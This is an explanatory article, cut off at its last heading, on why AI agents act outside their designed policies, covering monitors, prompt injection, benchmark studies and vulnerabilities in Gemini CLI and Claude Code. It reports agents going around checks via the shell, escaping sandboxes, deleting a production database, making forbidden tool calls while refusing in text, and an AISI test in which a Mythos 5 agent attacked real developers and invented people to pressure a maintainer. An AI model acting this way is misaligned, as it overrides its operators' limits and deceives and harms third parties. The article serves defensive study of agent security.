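# Runtime gaps between an AI agent's designed policy and its observed behaviour

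## What an agent's policy is and three ways it can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by acting on a computer. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI read and edit files, run commands, fetch web pages and call outside services. An agent's policy is the set of rules on which files, commands, tools, network addresses and data it may use. A designer writes these rules into a prompt, a configuration file or program code. The agent sometimes does what the designer meant to forbid. The software may apply a rule wrongly, the agent may reach the forbidden effect by a route that no check covers, or a rule may allow a service that can do more than the designer knew.

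The word "policy" has other, related meanings. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, lists uses ranging from privacy law to the polite tone of a business chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a trained model is itself a policy. Baracaldo uses the word to mean a set of requirements that a machine can enforce once someone has specified them. This sense is the useful one for an agent's actions because it leaves open whether the machine actually enforces the requirements.

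### From the model's output to an action

A language model by itself produces only text. The harness is the software around the model that turns this text into commands, file operations and tool calls. It sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model's output may include a request to use one of them, with details such as what text to write to which file. The harness extracts the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. One of the tools is usually a shell, which runs any command line it receives and so gives the agent access to nearly every program on the machine. Li, Huang and colleagues point out in *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) that, by default, whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the user who started the agent.

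Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair an online shop's software. The agent's policy has two rules. It may write files only inside the project folder, and it may contact only one machine on the network, a package server from which it downloads the code libraries the shop uses.

The developer could put these rules in the prompt as instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement because it relies only on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

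A permission check inside the harness is firmer. It compares each requested tool call with a list before the tool runs. An allowlist blocks everything except what it names, while a denylist blocks only what it names. If an allowlist omits something the agent legitimately needs, work stops and somebody soon complains, but a gap in a denylist lets a forbidden action pass unnoticed. This helps explain why a test cited in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) found most real command denylists fragile. The check can also prompt the user for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

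A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. The operating system can apply these limits to a program and everything it starts, so they hold whichever tool makes the request. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its workspace, and blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84%. The natural place to enforce the network rule is an egress proxy, a server that the agent's outgoing traffic must pass through and that can block it.

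A permission check, a sandbox and an egress proxy each contain an enforcement point, a component that receives the requested action and allows or blocks it. A prompt has no such component, so the model that requests the action also has to apply the prompt's rules.

### Intention, rule, enforcement and behaviour

Four things in this example are easy to confuse. The developer *intends* the agent to leave the rest of the machine alone and the shop's source code to stay private. The *written rule* names a folder and a host but mentions neither of these aims. What the *enforcement point lets through* depends on the code that compares a file's path with the folder's name, and on the settings that code has loaded. The agent's *observed behaviour* is what appears in the logs and on the disk.

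An agent's behaviour can look perfect while enforcement is broken, because an agent that never tries to write elsewhere never exposes a faulty check. An agent can also defeat the developer's intention while every check works as written, and no enforcement mechanism can prevent this. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes a set of conditions for releasing high-risk AI actions, notes that monitors in general take their policy as given, and that the concept of a monitor does not specify which approvals or evidence the policy should require. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address errors in the policy itself.

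### Three questions about a violation

When an agent does something its designer meant to forbid, the first question is whether the action passed through the enforcement point. If it did not, the agent took an alternative path. For example, a harness might correctly check every call to its file-writing tool against the project folder, but that check never runs if the agent writes to the developer's home folder with a shell command. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The access checks were in individual tools, so a write that the file tool blocked would succeed through the shell. Similarly, the built-in tool for fetching web pages checked the host, but the shell did not.

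An implementation is incorrect if an action reaches the enforcement point but the written rule is missing there, not applied by the software, or computed wrongly. For example, suppose the agent may write only inside a project folder called "shop", and the check tests only whether a path begins with those letters. The check will then also approve a write to the neighbouring folder "shop-backup". Or the network rule may be in a configuration file that the harness never loads, so the agent can connect to any host even though the developer can see the rule in the file.

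In the remaining violations, the check ran and gave the right answer, but the rule may have permitted something that could do more than the designer intended. An agent's permitted surface is everything it can reach or invoke through what the policy allows. If that surface contains a flaw or an unforeseen ability, it is a vulnerable permitted surface. Suppose the package server accepts uploads as well as downloads, since developers also publish libraries there. The agent can then publish the shop's source code while contacting only the one host it is allowed to contact. After an attacker got data out of one of its own products through an approved domain, Anthropic concluded that an entry on a network allowlist is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, because it gives the agent every function reachable at that address.

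Whether a failure is an alternative path or an incorrect implementation depends on what the designer built. If the harness has a check for shell commands but fails to run it, the implementation is incorrect. If it has no such check, the shell is an alternative path. Real incidents can also combine the failures. For example, an agent might write a settings file inside the project folder, as the rule allows, and the developer's editor might later run harmful commands from that file outside the sandbox. The write would exploit a vulnerable permitted surface, and the commands would run along an alternative path.

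*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for this division. It presents FORGE, a monitor that treats the agent as untrusted and checks each action from outside it. FORGE's guarantee rests on three assumptions: that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, that the facts supplied to the monitor are accurate, and that the written policy matches what the user wants. An alternative path breaks the first assumption, and a vulnerable permitted surface breaks the third. Inaccurate facts break the second and produce one common kind of incorrect implementation, in which the check's logic is correct but is applied to a file or command other than the one the agent actually uses.

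### The reference monitor

The theory behind these distinctions long predates language models. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. The study's central idea is the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of use. A mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, must always be invoked, and must be small enough to analyse and test with assurance that the analysis and tests are complete.

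An alternative path breaks the requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The monitor must also be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly in all cases, and an incorrect implementation defeats that purpose. A small check can still be wrong, but someone has a chance of finding the error. Tampering usually follows from another failure. If the allowlist is in a file inside the project folder, the agent may edit it, and that permitted write changes the rule for every later action. A vulnerable permitted surface need not break any of the three requirements. In the example, the package server receives the source code through a monitor that may be tamper-proof, always invoked and proved correct.

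Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which worked on the user's behalf with the memory check mostly switched off, so the system did not always invoke the monitor. Even if the supervisor counted as part of the monitor, it and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A harness that checks its file tool and hands everything else to the shell has the same weakness. Li and colleagues judge that rules in a prompt satisfy none of the three requirements.

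Complete mediation has been a design principle in computer science since 1975. It requires a check of authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Confirming that a system meets this requirement is hard. *From Intent to Execution Grant* assumes that the deployment provides complete mediation and excludes alternative paths. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway in the operating system's kernel for agents' tool calls. Its author had claimed that all 123 paths from the agent to the system were mediated, but withdrew the claim after a later version of the test counted 59 paths on the running system and found mediation on 43 of them.

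A monitor's coverage depends heavily on where it is placed. *Kairos* (2026), a design for monitoring agents at the system boundary, compares two positions. A monitor at the point where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares, and a command declared as "run the tests" can open undeclared files and connections. A monitor at the input and output layer, with an isolation layer that closes every other channel, observes the actual effects but has less information about their purpose. *Kairos* acknowledges that authorisation often depends on the origin of the data, which the monitor can only approximate, and on an intention that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block must therefore either block some legitimate work or allow some attacks.

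### The confused deputy

An action can pass every check and still have a forbidden outcome. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story in which this happens. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler was allowed to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

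Hardy finds no single faulty line of code. The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its licence. The problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which it was using for which file. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and the compiler would use only that token to write there.

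An agent is in a similar position to the compiler. It acts with the user's authority, and it takes in documents, web pages and tool results that other people wrote. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that leads it to follow an attacker's instructions. Palumbo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a summary of a supplier's document, which contains a line telling the agent to send internal data to an outside address. The agent is allowed to read the data and to send email. A check that looks at each call separately would allow both, because the problem is the combination of the two.

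### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a flawless monitor has limits, and Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what they are. Schneider considered mechanisms that observe a program's steps as it runs and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Write σ for one execution, meaning one sequence of steps, and Π for the set of all executions that a program can produce. A policy P is a condition on Π. Since the monitor observes a single execution, it can enforce P only if P reduces to some test P̂ on executions taken one at a time:

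P(Π) holds exactly when P̂(σ) holds for every σ in Π.

Two further conditions follow because the monitor cannot look ahead. First, if an unfinished execution fails the test, every continuation of it must also fail, because the program might stop at that point and the monitor cannot wait for a later step to correct the failure. Second, any execution that fails must do so after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never act. Policies that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens.

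Both written rules in the example qualify, since a single write or a single connection is enough to break them. The developer's wish to keep the source code private does not qualify, because it concerns information flow. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret had been different, and no single execution can show that. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule instead, such as Schneider's example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. Applied literally to the shop, that rule would stop the agent from downloading a library once it had looked at the code. FORGE uses a more precise rule, which blocks a message to an outside recipient when recorded dependencies link the message to both untrusted input and sensitive data. This blocks less legitimate work but requires an accurate record of what influenced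 what.

The substitute rule also has to cover every way of sending, because any it misses is an alternative path. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target", and that the definition of "send" must include them all.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), added a distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and actions that it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can refuse the login, but it cannot enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", which is also a safety property, because it cannot stop time from passing. An agent's designer faces the same limit when an action takes effect outside the machine. Once the package server has accepted an upload, the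 egress proxy may have a detailed record of it but cannot reverse it.

### Attackers, and agents pursuing their task

Unlike prompt injection, many violations involve nobody who wants the forbidden effect. Anthropic distinguishes three sources of harm: user requests, whether malicious or careless; attacks by outsiders; and harmful actions by the model that no one asked for. On the third, it says that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, "often by routing around restrictions nobody thought to write down". Its examples include Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Baracaldo cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing, with no attacker involved. Rashidi reports a measurement of benign actions outside the scope of the task, at rates of up to 17.1% under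 realistic prompting, and found that none of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with such actions.

The three questions apply whether or not there is an attacker. A shell command that writes outside the project folder takes the same alternative path whether a poisoned web page prompted it or the agent was looking for somewhere to put a temporary file. But the cause affects which defences help. A filter that looks for hostile instructions has nothing to detect when an agent works around a blocked download to finish its job, whereas a sandbox that covers the shell stops the write in both cases. The likely failures also differ, because an attacker searches for the most damaging gap, while an agent doing its ordinary work tends to find one that helps it finish its task.

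### What a test can establish

A policy makes a universal claim, that no sequence of actions produces the forbidden effect. Adversarial testing consists of deliberate attempts, by people, programs or other models, to produce it. One success refutes the claim for the version and configuration under test. A failure shows only that this attempt did not work. Anderson wrote this of the "tiger teams" that broke into computers to test them: when such a team fails, one can conclude only that the security of the system is unknown, since the result depends so heavily on the skill of the people in the team. (In 1972 the question was academic, because no known team had yet failed.)

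With an agent, a failed attack is even harder to interpret. The enforcement point may have blocked the action, or the model may never have requested it, and the same prompt can lead to a different request on the next run. A tester can remove that uncertainty by sending requests directly to the enforcement point, without the model. This shows fairly well whether the policy is implemented correctly, but only for the routes the tester has thought of. For example, if every test write through the file tool is refused, that doesn't show whether the same writes would be refused through the shell.

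## Policies that exist only as instructions to the model

Nothing outside the model enforces a rule that exists only in a prompt, so the rule holds only if the model applies it every time. τ²-bench, a public benchmark for customer-service agents, makes the consequences measurable. In its airline tasks, one model plays the agent, another plays the customer, and a program compares the final booking database with the correct final state. The agent receives the airline's rules as a prose document, but its tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the document doesn't permit.

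### One forbidden cancellation

The airline's policy allows a customer to cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the booking is business class, or they have insurance that covers the reason. Suppose a customer who bought an uninsured economy ticket a week ago asks to cancel it and claims to have booked it this morning.

The agent can look up the booking time in the reservation record, but the model relies on what the customer says and requests the cancellation tool with the reservation number. The harness passes the request to the tool, which confirms that the reservation exists, sets its status to "cancelled" and returns no error. The agent then tells the customer that the cancellation went through. Nothing in the transcript looks like a failure, but the database is wrong. The rule that a customer may change the passengers on a booking but not how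 many there are can fail in the same way, because the tool accepts a longer or shorter list of names.

This is an incorrect implementation. The request reaches the one component that could refuse it, the tool, and the rule is missing there.

### Checks before each write

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran all 50 airline tasks five times each with the small model GPT-4o mini as the agent. The agent succeeded in 29.6% of the 250 runs and completed only 8.0% of the tasks in all five runs. 78% of the failures were what they call silent wrong-state failures, in which the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

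That figure covers more than broken rules, since an agent that forgets a change the customer was entitled to also leaves the database wrong without causing an error. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) counted violations directly, with the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. Of the agent's 353 calls to tools that change the database, 234 (66.3%) broke at least one of the 16 airline rules the paper encoded. Many of these violations come from one rule, which requires the customer's explicit "yes" before a change. If one "yes" may cover several changes announced together, the share of calls that break a rule falls to 36.8%.

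The remedy that Reddy and colleagues tested is a small function that runs between the model's request and the tool:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The function calls no model and changes nothing. In the cancellation example, it would read the booking time from the database, find no permitted ground for cancelling and return a refusal with a reason, so that the agent can plan again. The four checks of this kind cover cancellations, baggage charges, the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not yet read. With them, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same gain. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check rejected something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the checks handled it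 correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16.

The checks take almost no computing time, but they make mistakes. An audit found that all 161 of the cancellation check's rejections were correct, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 were wrong. The agent also doesn't always recover from a correct rejection. In one task it kept being rejected and failed all five times. With the stronger model GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in one unreplicated set of runs, although results worsened on three tasks in which checks fired. If a check crashes, the harness lets the request through, which avoids blocking legitimate work but reopens the gap, a trade-off that a security engineer might dispute.

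τ²-bench's retail tasks make a useful comparison, because the tools there already refuse many forbidden requests. Checks brought no benefit in that setting (62.5% success without them and 57.8% with them, a difference within the noise). This supports the diagnosis that the trouble lies in tools that accept anything well formed. It remains unclear how much of the airline gain a more forceful prompt would have achieved, since Reddy and colleagues did not test one. They also wrote the checks from the same policy and evaluated them on the same tasks.

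### Rules that drop out of the context

Unlike the airline agent, a long-running agent may not have its rules in its current input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness assembles each input from the history and cuts or summarises older parts. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that maintains a code repository and is told early on to delete release files only if a verification step succeeds. Even without an attacker, the harness may drop this instruction as comments, logs and tool results pile up, or shorten it to something like "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions that the original forbade.

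To measure this, Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded histories from two agent frameworks, AutoGen and OpenHands, under increasing pressure on the available space. The measure of pressure is

ρ = (length of the ordinary material competing for space) / (space available for it),

so that above ρ = 1 something has to go. A rule in the protected system text survived at every level tested. A rule stored as an ordinary message did much worse. AutoGen's token-limited setting kept it in 15% of cases at ρ = 0.5 and in none from ρ = 0.75 upwards. Two OpenHands settings kept it in every case up to 0.75 and in none from ρ = 1. One of them dropped the rule and the other weakened it.

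These are stress tests. In the original recordings ρ never exceeded 0.113, so none of those agents had come close to losing a rule this way. The study shows that harnesses can lose rules, but not whether or how often this leads an agent to take a forbidden action. In a further 90 runs with five models, the rule was missing or damaged 20 times and no model proposed a forbidden action, perhaps because the tool descriptions still hinted at what was allowed.

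As a simple fix, the harness can check before each call to the model that every applicable rule fits into the input, and stop if one does not. When Santos-Grueiro supplied more rules than would fit, the harness carried on with an incomplete set in 25 of 48 cases. With the check, it stopped in all 25.

### Refusing in text while making the call

A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its input and the model cites it in its answer. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with mock tools in six fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Most runs included a request for something the rules forbade, such as patient records, and many used a known technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The system prompt was neutral, told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool, or encouraged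 it to use tools freely. The tests produced 17,420 usable results.

Even with the safety prompt in place, all six models sometimes made a forbidden call while refusing the request in their final text. This happened in 219 runs, about 5% of those that sought forbidden data under that prompt. The rate depended heavily on the model and the prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals.

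The scoring is based on the last message, after all tool calls have ended, so some of these models may have fetched the data before switching to a refusal. That makes the behaviour less contradictory than it sounds. But an operator who reads only the answers would see the refusal and not that the tool had already run.

A rule may go unenforced if the designer relies on the model to apply it and the model relies on the tools, as one run suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that the request was manipulative and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The tools in that run did have them, and the calls failed. The same calls would have succeeded in the runs without such controls.

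### Warnings that stop nothing

Many agent frameworks have the model review its own plan before acting, but this review enforces a policy only if the harness acts on the result. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined five frameworks and found that the review was advisory by default in all of them. If it flagged a dangerous step, the harness logged the warning and carried on. The frameworks' developers had added self-review to improve the quality of the work and had not planned for attackers.

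Wang inserted harmful steps into agents' plans and measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the forbidden effect. The comparison kept the same reviewer and changed only whether its warnings aborted the run. Aborting the run cut the rate from 48.3% to 10.8% across a pool of models. For five commercial models on the main set of tasks, the rate fell from 26.4–58.0% to at most 2.0%. False alarms stopped about 2% of harmless tasks.

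The argument behind the experiment separates two probabilities. Let p_d be the chance that the review flags an attack and p_e the chance that the harness then halts. Wang derives

attack success rate ≥ 1 − p_d · p_e.

If p_e is close to zero, a better reviewer makes almost no difference. This conclusion is sound, but the formula fits the measurements badly. With the study's estimate of 0.71 for p_d, attacks should succeed nearly always when the harness does not act on warnings, and at least 29% of the time when it does. Both measured rates are well below these predictions. Many attacks must have failed for reasons the formula leaves out, such as the model abandoning the harmful step on its own. The before-and-after comparison is still valid because it does not depend on the formula.

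It generously assumes that the attacker can write directly into the agent's plan. Attacks that hid instructions in tool results succeeded only 1.8% of the time, even when the harness ignored warnings. Halting on a warning also works only if the harness can read the warning. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on Grok-4 still succeeded 47.3% of the time with halting switched on, which Wang attributes to warnings that the harness could not parse.

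### Compiling clauses into checks on tool calls

The natural fix is to move the rules out of the prompt and into code that runs before each tool call. Writing these checks by hand is slow, and a company's policy may run to many pages, so *NOMOS* automates the work. A language model reads the policy once, clause by clause, and proposes rules. Each rule lists the tools it applies to, a condition from a fixed list, and the policy sentence it came from. At run time, ordinary code evaluates the condition using facts from tool results and the user's own messages. It does not use the agent's claims, so an injected "the user has approved this" has no effect.

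Rules that a model extracts are not safe to enforce without testing. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the first step. *NOMOS* therefore tests each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments. It repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. When Yu and colleagues switched these tests off, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work.

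Such tests miss some errors because the rule runs as written but misstates the policy. In a telecoms policy, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment was encoded as a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Replaying the rule over old transcripts exposed the mistake, because it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

The compiled rules cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of database-changing calls in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate, hand-written set of rules, which avoids judging the checks by their own rules. The airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353 because the checks refused 226 attempts. Its task success still rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, though that difference alone is within the noise. The share of tasks that succeeded repeatedly rose more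 clearly. In retail, success was about the same with and without the checks.

#### A rule weaker than its clause

Yu and colleagues also tried the method on AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. The benchmark has no written policies, so they wrote a one-page policy for each workplace, and these rules may happen to suit the attacks. Success rates for the attacks and for ordinary work were as follows.

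| Setting | Attacks, no checks | Attacks, with checks | Ordinary tasks, no checks | Ordinary tasks, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack (team messaging) | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace (email, files, calendar) | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The travel figure represents five successful attacks. Four needed no tool call, because the attacker only wanted the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer. In the fifth, an injected instruction led the agent to create a calendar entry for a hotel booking. The written clause allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change, and it approved the entry because the user had asked the agent to send an email. This is also an incorrect implementation,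 but here the error is inside the enforcement point. A second compilation of the same policy produced a stricter rule that would have blocked the call, so the outcome depended partly on chance in the extraction.

Rules can err in the other direction as well. "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" became a check that also refused cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy permits. And a rule can match its clause perfectly and still let harm through. The banking policy allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, and in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent sent an injected payment to such a person. The attacker gained nothing, but the user had not asked for the payment. Here the fault lies in the policy's permission, which makes it a vulnerable permitted surface. (These counts concern calls that actually ran, which can differ from the attacks a benchmark reports.)

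### Rules that stay in prose

A rule can be compiled when a program can decide from the request and the recorded facts whether it holds. Rules about the booking time or the number of passengers can be compiled, but rules that depend on legal interpretation or human judgement cannot, and neither can a demand for a polite tone. Baracaldo uses the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. The concept is vague, so it can only be enforced with another statistical method, which has no guarantees. Sometimes code can check only part of a fairly exact rule. The airline agent must list the details of a change and then obtain a "yes". Code can look for the "yes", but Yu and colleagues found no mechanical test for whether the list was adequate.

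The Slack result in the table has a different cause. The compiled rule lets the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user named, which blocks an attacker's address. But users of a messaging tool often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, sent to the team. The agent has to find the article's link by reading messages, just as it would find an attacker's link. The rule cannot distinguish the two, so it blocks most ordinary work.

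Prompts are still useful for such rules and for others. In *Mind the GAP*, the safety prompt raised the share of runs without a forbidden call in all six models, from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Blocking the calls in code had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them, although it reduced the private data that reached their answers. On the banking tasks, repeating the user's request in the prompt cut successful attacks from 46.5% to 31.9% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. A prompt thus reduces how often the agent tries something forbidden, which matters most where no check exists. Baracaldo objects to using a prompt alone for rules that code could enforce, such as who may delete a database.

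### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, saw how agents may behave when an important limit is in neither the code nor the prompt. AISI tests how well new models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks, where an agent must, for example, find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two such networks with seven models and 122 runs.

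AISI set one technical limit by running the agents in virtual machines separated from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas in some of Anthropic's evaluations the operators wrongly believed the tests were offline. AISI had also had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off to measure the models' full ability. The remaining limit was an expectation that agents would attack only the simulated network. AISI had not specifically told them to stay off the open internet or to refrain from deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction.

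In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

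The counts cannot be used to estimate a general rate. The runs were not independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions in public places where later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. The faulty descriptions explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also went outside the scope in some runs where they had everything they needed.

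AISI is also uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people, according to a passage of the technical report that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably real, but it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

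On 23 October 2026 AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack on the open-source project and draws wider lessons. The agents in the July runs had no specific instruction against such actions, so the incident does not show whether an explicit ban would have stopped them. AISI is now building finer network controls for its own tests, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run.

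## Restrictions that were configured but not applied

A rule in a configuration file has an advantage over a rule in a prompt only if the software applies it. The software must load the file and check it before the action takes place, in whichever mode the operator is using. If any of these steps fails, the operator may not notice for months, because permitted work still succeeds. A negative test can reveal the failure. Someone attempts an action that the policy forbids and checks whether the software blocks it.

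### Gemini CLI with nobody at the keyboard

Many developers run Google's Gemini CLI agent unattended. GitHub, a code-sharing site, can start the agent automatically when someone files a bug report or submits a pull request (a proposed code change). Google supplies a ready-made job for this, run-gemini-cli. On a public project anyone can do either, so the agent reads text from strangers and may work in a folder that one of them has altered.

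On 24 April 2026, Google disclosed two defects in this unattended use, which programmers call headless mode. The advisory, OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), carries a severity score of 10.0, the highest on the standard scale.

One defect was in how Gemini CLI decided whether to trust a project folder. Such a folder can contain Gemini CLI configuration files that set environment variables, which are named values that programs read and that can change what they run. In interactive use, the developer had to declare the folder trusted before Gemini CLI would process these files. In headless mode there was nobody to ask, and Gemini CLI treated every folder as trusted. A pull request could therefore include settings that made the machine run the submitter's code. The attacker didn't need to deceive the model, because the harness itself loaded the harmful settings.

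The other defect concerned the list of permitted tools. An operator could specify in a settings file that the agent might run only certain shell commands, and Google recommended a strict list for jobs that sort bug reports submitted by strangers. Such jobs may also use a mode called `--yolo`, in which the agent acts without asking for approval. In that mode Gemini CLI ignored the detailed part of the list, which the operator believed had taken the place of a person's approval. A rule that permitted only `echo`, a command that prints text, therefore permitted every command, and a prompt injection in a bug report could lead the agent to run whatever the attacker chose.

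Careful operators were exposed too. Google credits two researchers with reporting the issue, Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. According to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged demonstrated the attack on the repository of Gemini CLI itself, using the configuration that Google's documentation recommends for untrusted input. (Meged also reported a series of flaws in Claude Code's GitHub workflow, which belong with errors in how checks interpret commands.)

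Both defects are incorrect implementations. In the first, one mode lacked the rule that a folder needs someone's trust. In the second, the operator had written a rule and the program had a component to apply it, but one mode skipped the comparison.

Google fixed these problems in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of the GitHub job. Gemini CLI now applies the detailed list in `--yolo` mode as well. Headless mode no longer trusts a folder by default, so an operator who wants the folder's settings to load has to set a variable that declares it trusted. In its advisory, Google tells operators to set the variable if only trusted colleagues can supply the input. If strangers can, operators should follow Google's guidance on hardening the job before setting it.

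This makes trust an explicit decision, but the software cannot check whether the operator did the hardening. Someone who sets the variable only to fix a broken job is again exposed to hostile configuration files. Google also warned that some jobs may fail silently after the update, because the allowlist now blocks commands they depended on. Those jobs had presumably been running commands outside their own allowlists without anyone noticing. Operators who pinned their job to an older version of Gemini CLI keep the defects until they change that setting.

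Two short tests would have exposed the faults. To test the list, a tester permits one harmless command, starts the agent in `--yolo` mode, requests a different harmless command and checks that the program refuses it. To test folder trust, the tester puts a setting with a visible but harmless effect into an untrusted folder, starts the agent in headless mode and checks that the effect does not appear. Both tests could have passed in interactive mode, because interactive use required trust and the list failed only under `--yolo`. Google does not explain in the advisory why its testing missed the defects.

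### Claude Code before the trust question

Gemini CLI skipped the trust prompt in headless mode, while Claude Code showed it, but in some cases too late. Outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code to Anthropic between mid-2025 and January 2026, and in three of them, code ran before the user had agreed to anything.

In the most direct case, a developer downloads a project to review someone's proposed change. The project's settings file defines a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in its operation. When the developer starts Claude Code in the project folder, the program is supposed to ask whether they trust the folder. But Claude Code read the settings and ran the hook before it displayed the question, so the attacker's command would already have run even if the developer answered "no". In the other two flaws, the program also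 processed input from the folder before establishing whether to trust it.

A harness reads settings early because they determine how it starts, but these settings came from the folder being judged. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof applies here in an unusual way, because the untrusted party was able to configure the program before the monitor started.

All three fixes make Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the trust question before it parses or executes anything in the project's own configuration. Parsing has to wait too, because reading a hostile file can itself trigger a flaw. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its configuration and any connection from the same machine like a request from the internet. These all feel local and can happen before the user has consented.

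The corresponding negative test is to put a harmless hook, such as one that creates an empty file, in an unfamiliar folder, then start Claude Code and leave the question unanswered. If the file appears, the check comes too late. The more obvious test, answering "no" and confirming that the program declines to continue, would miss the flaw because the refusal worked but came after the hook had run. Anthropic lists the flaws among the risks it missed but does not describe what its tests had covered.

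### Docker Sandboxes after a kit has changed

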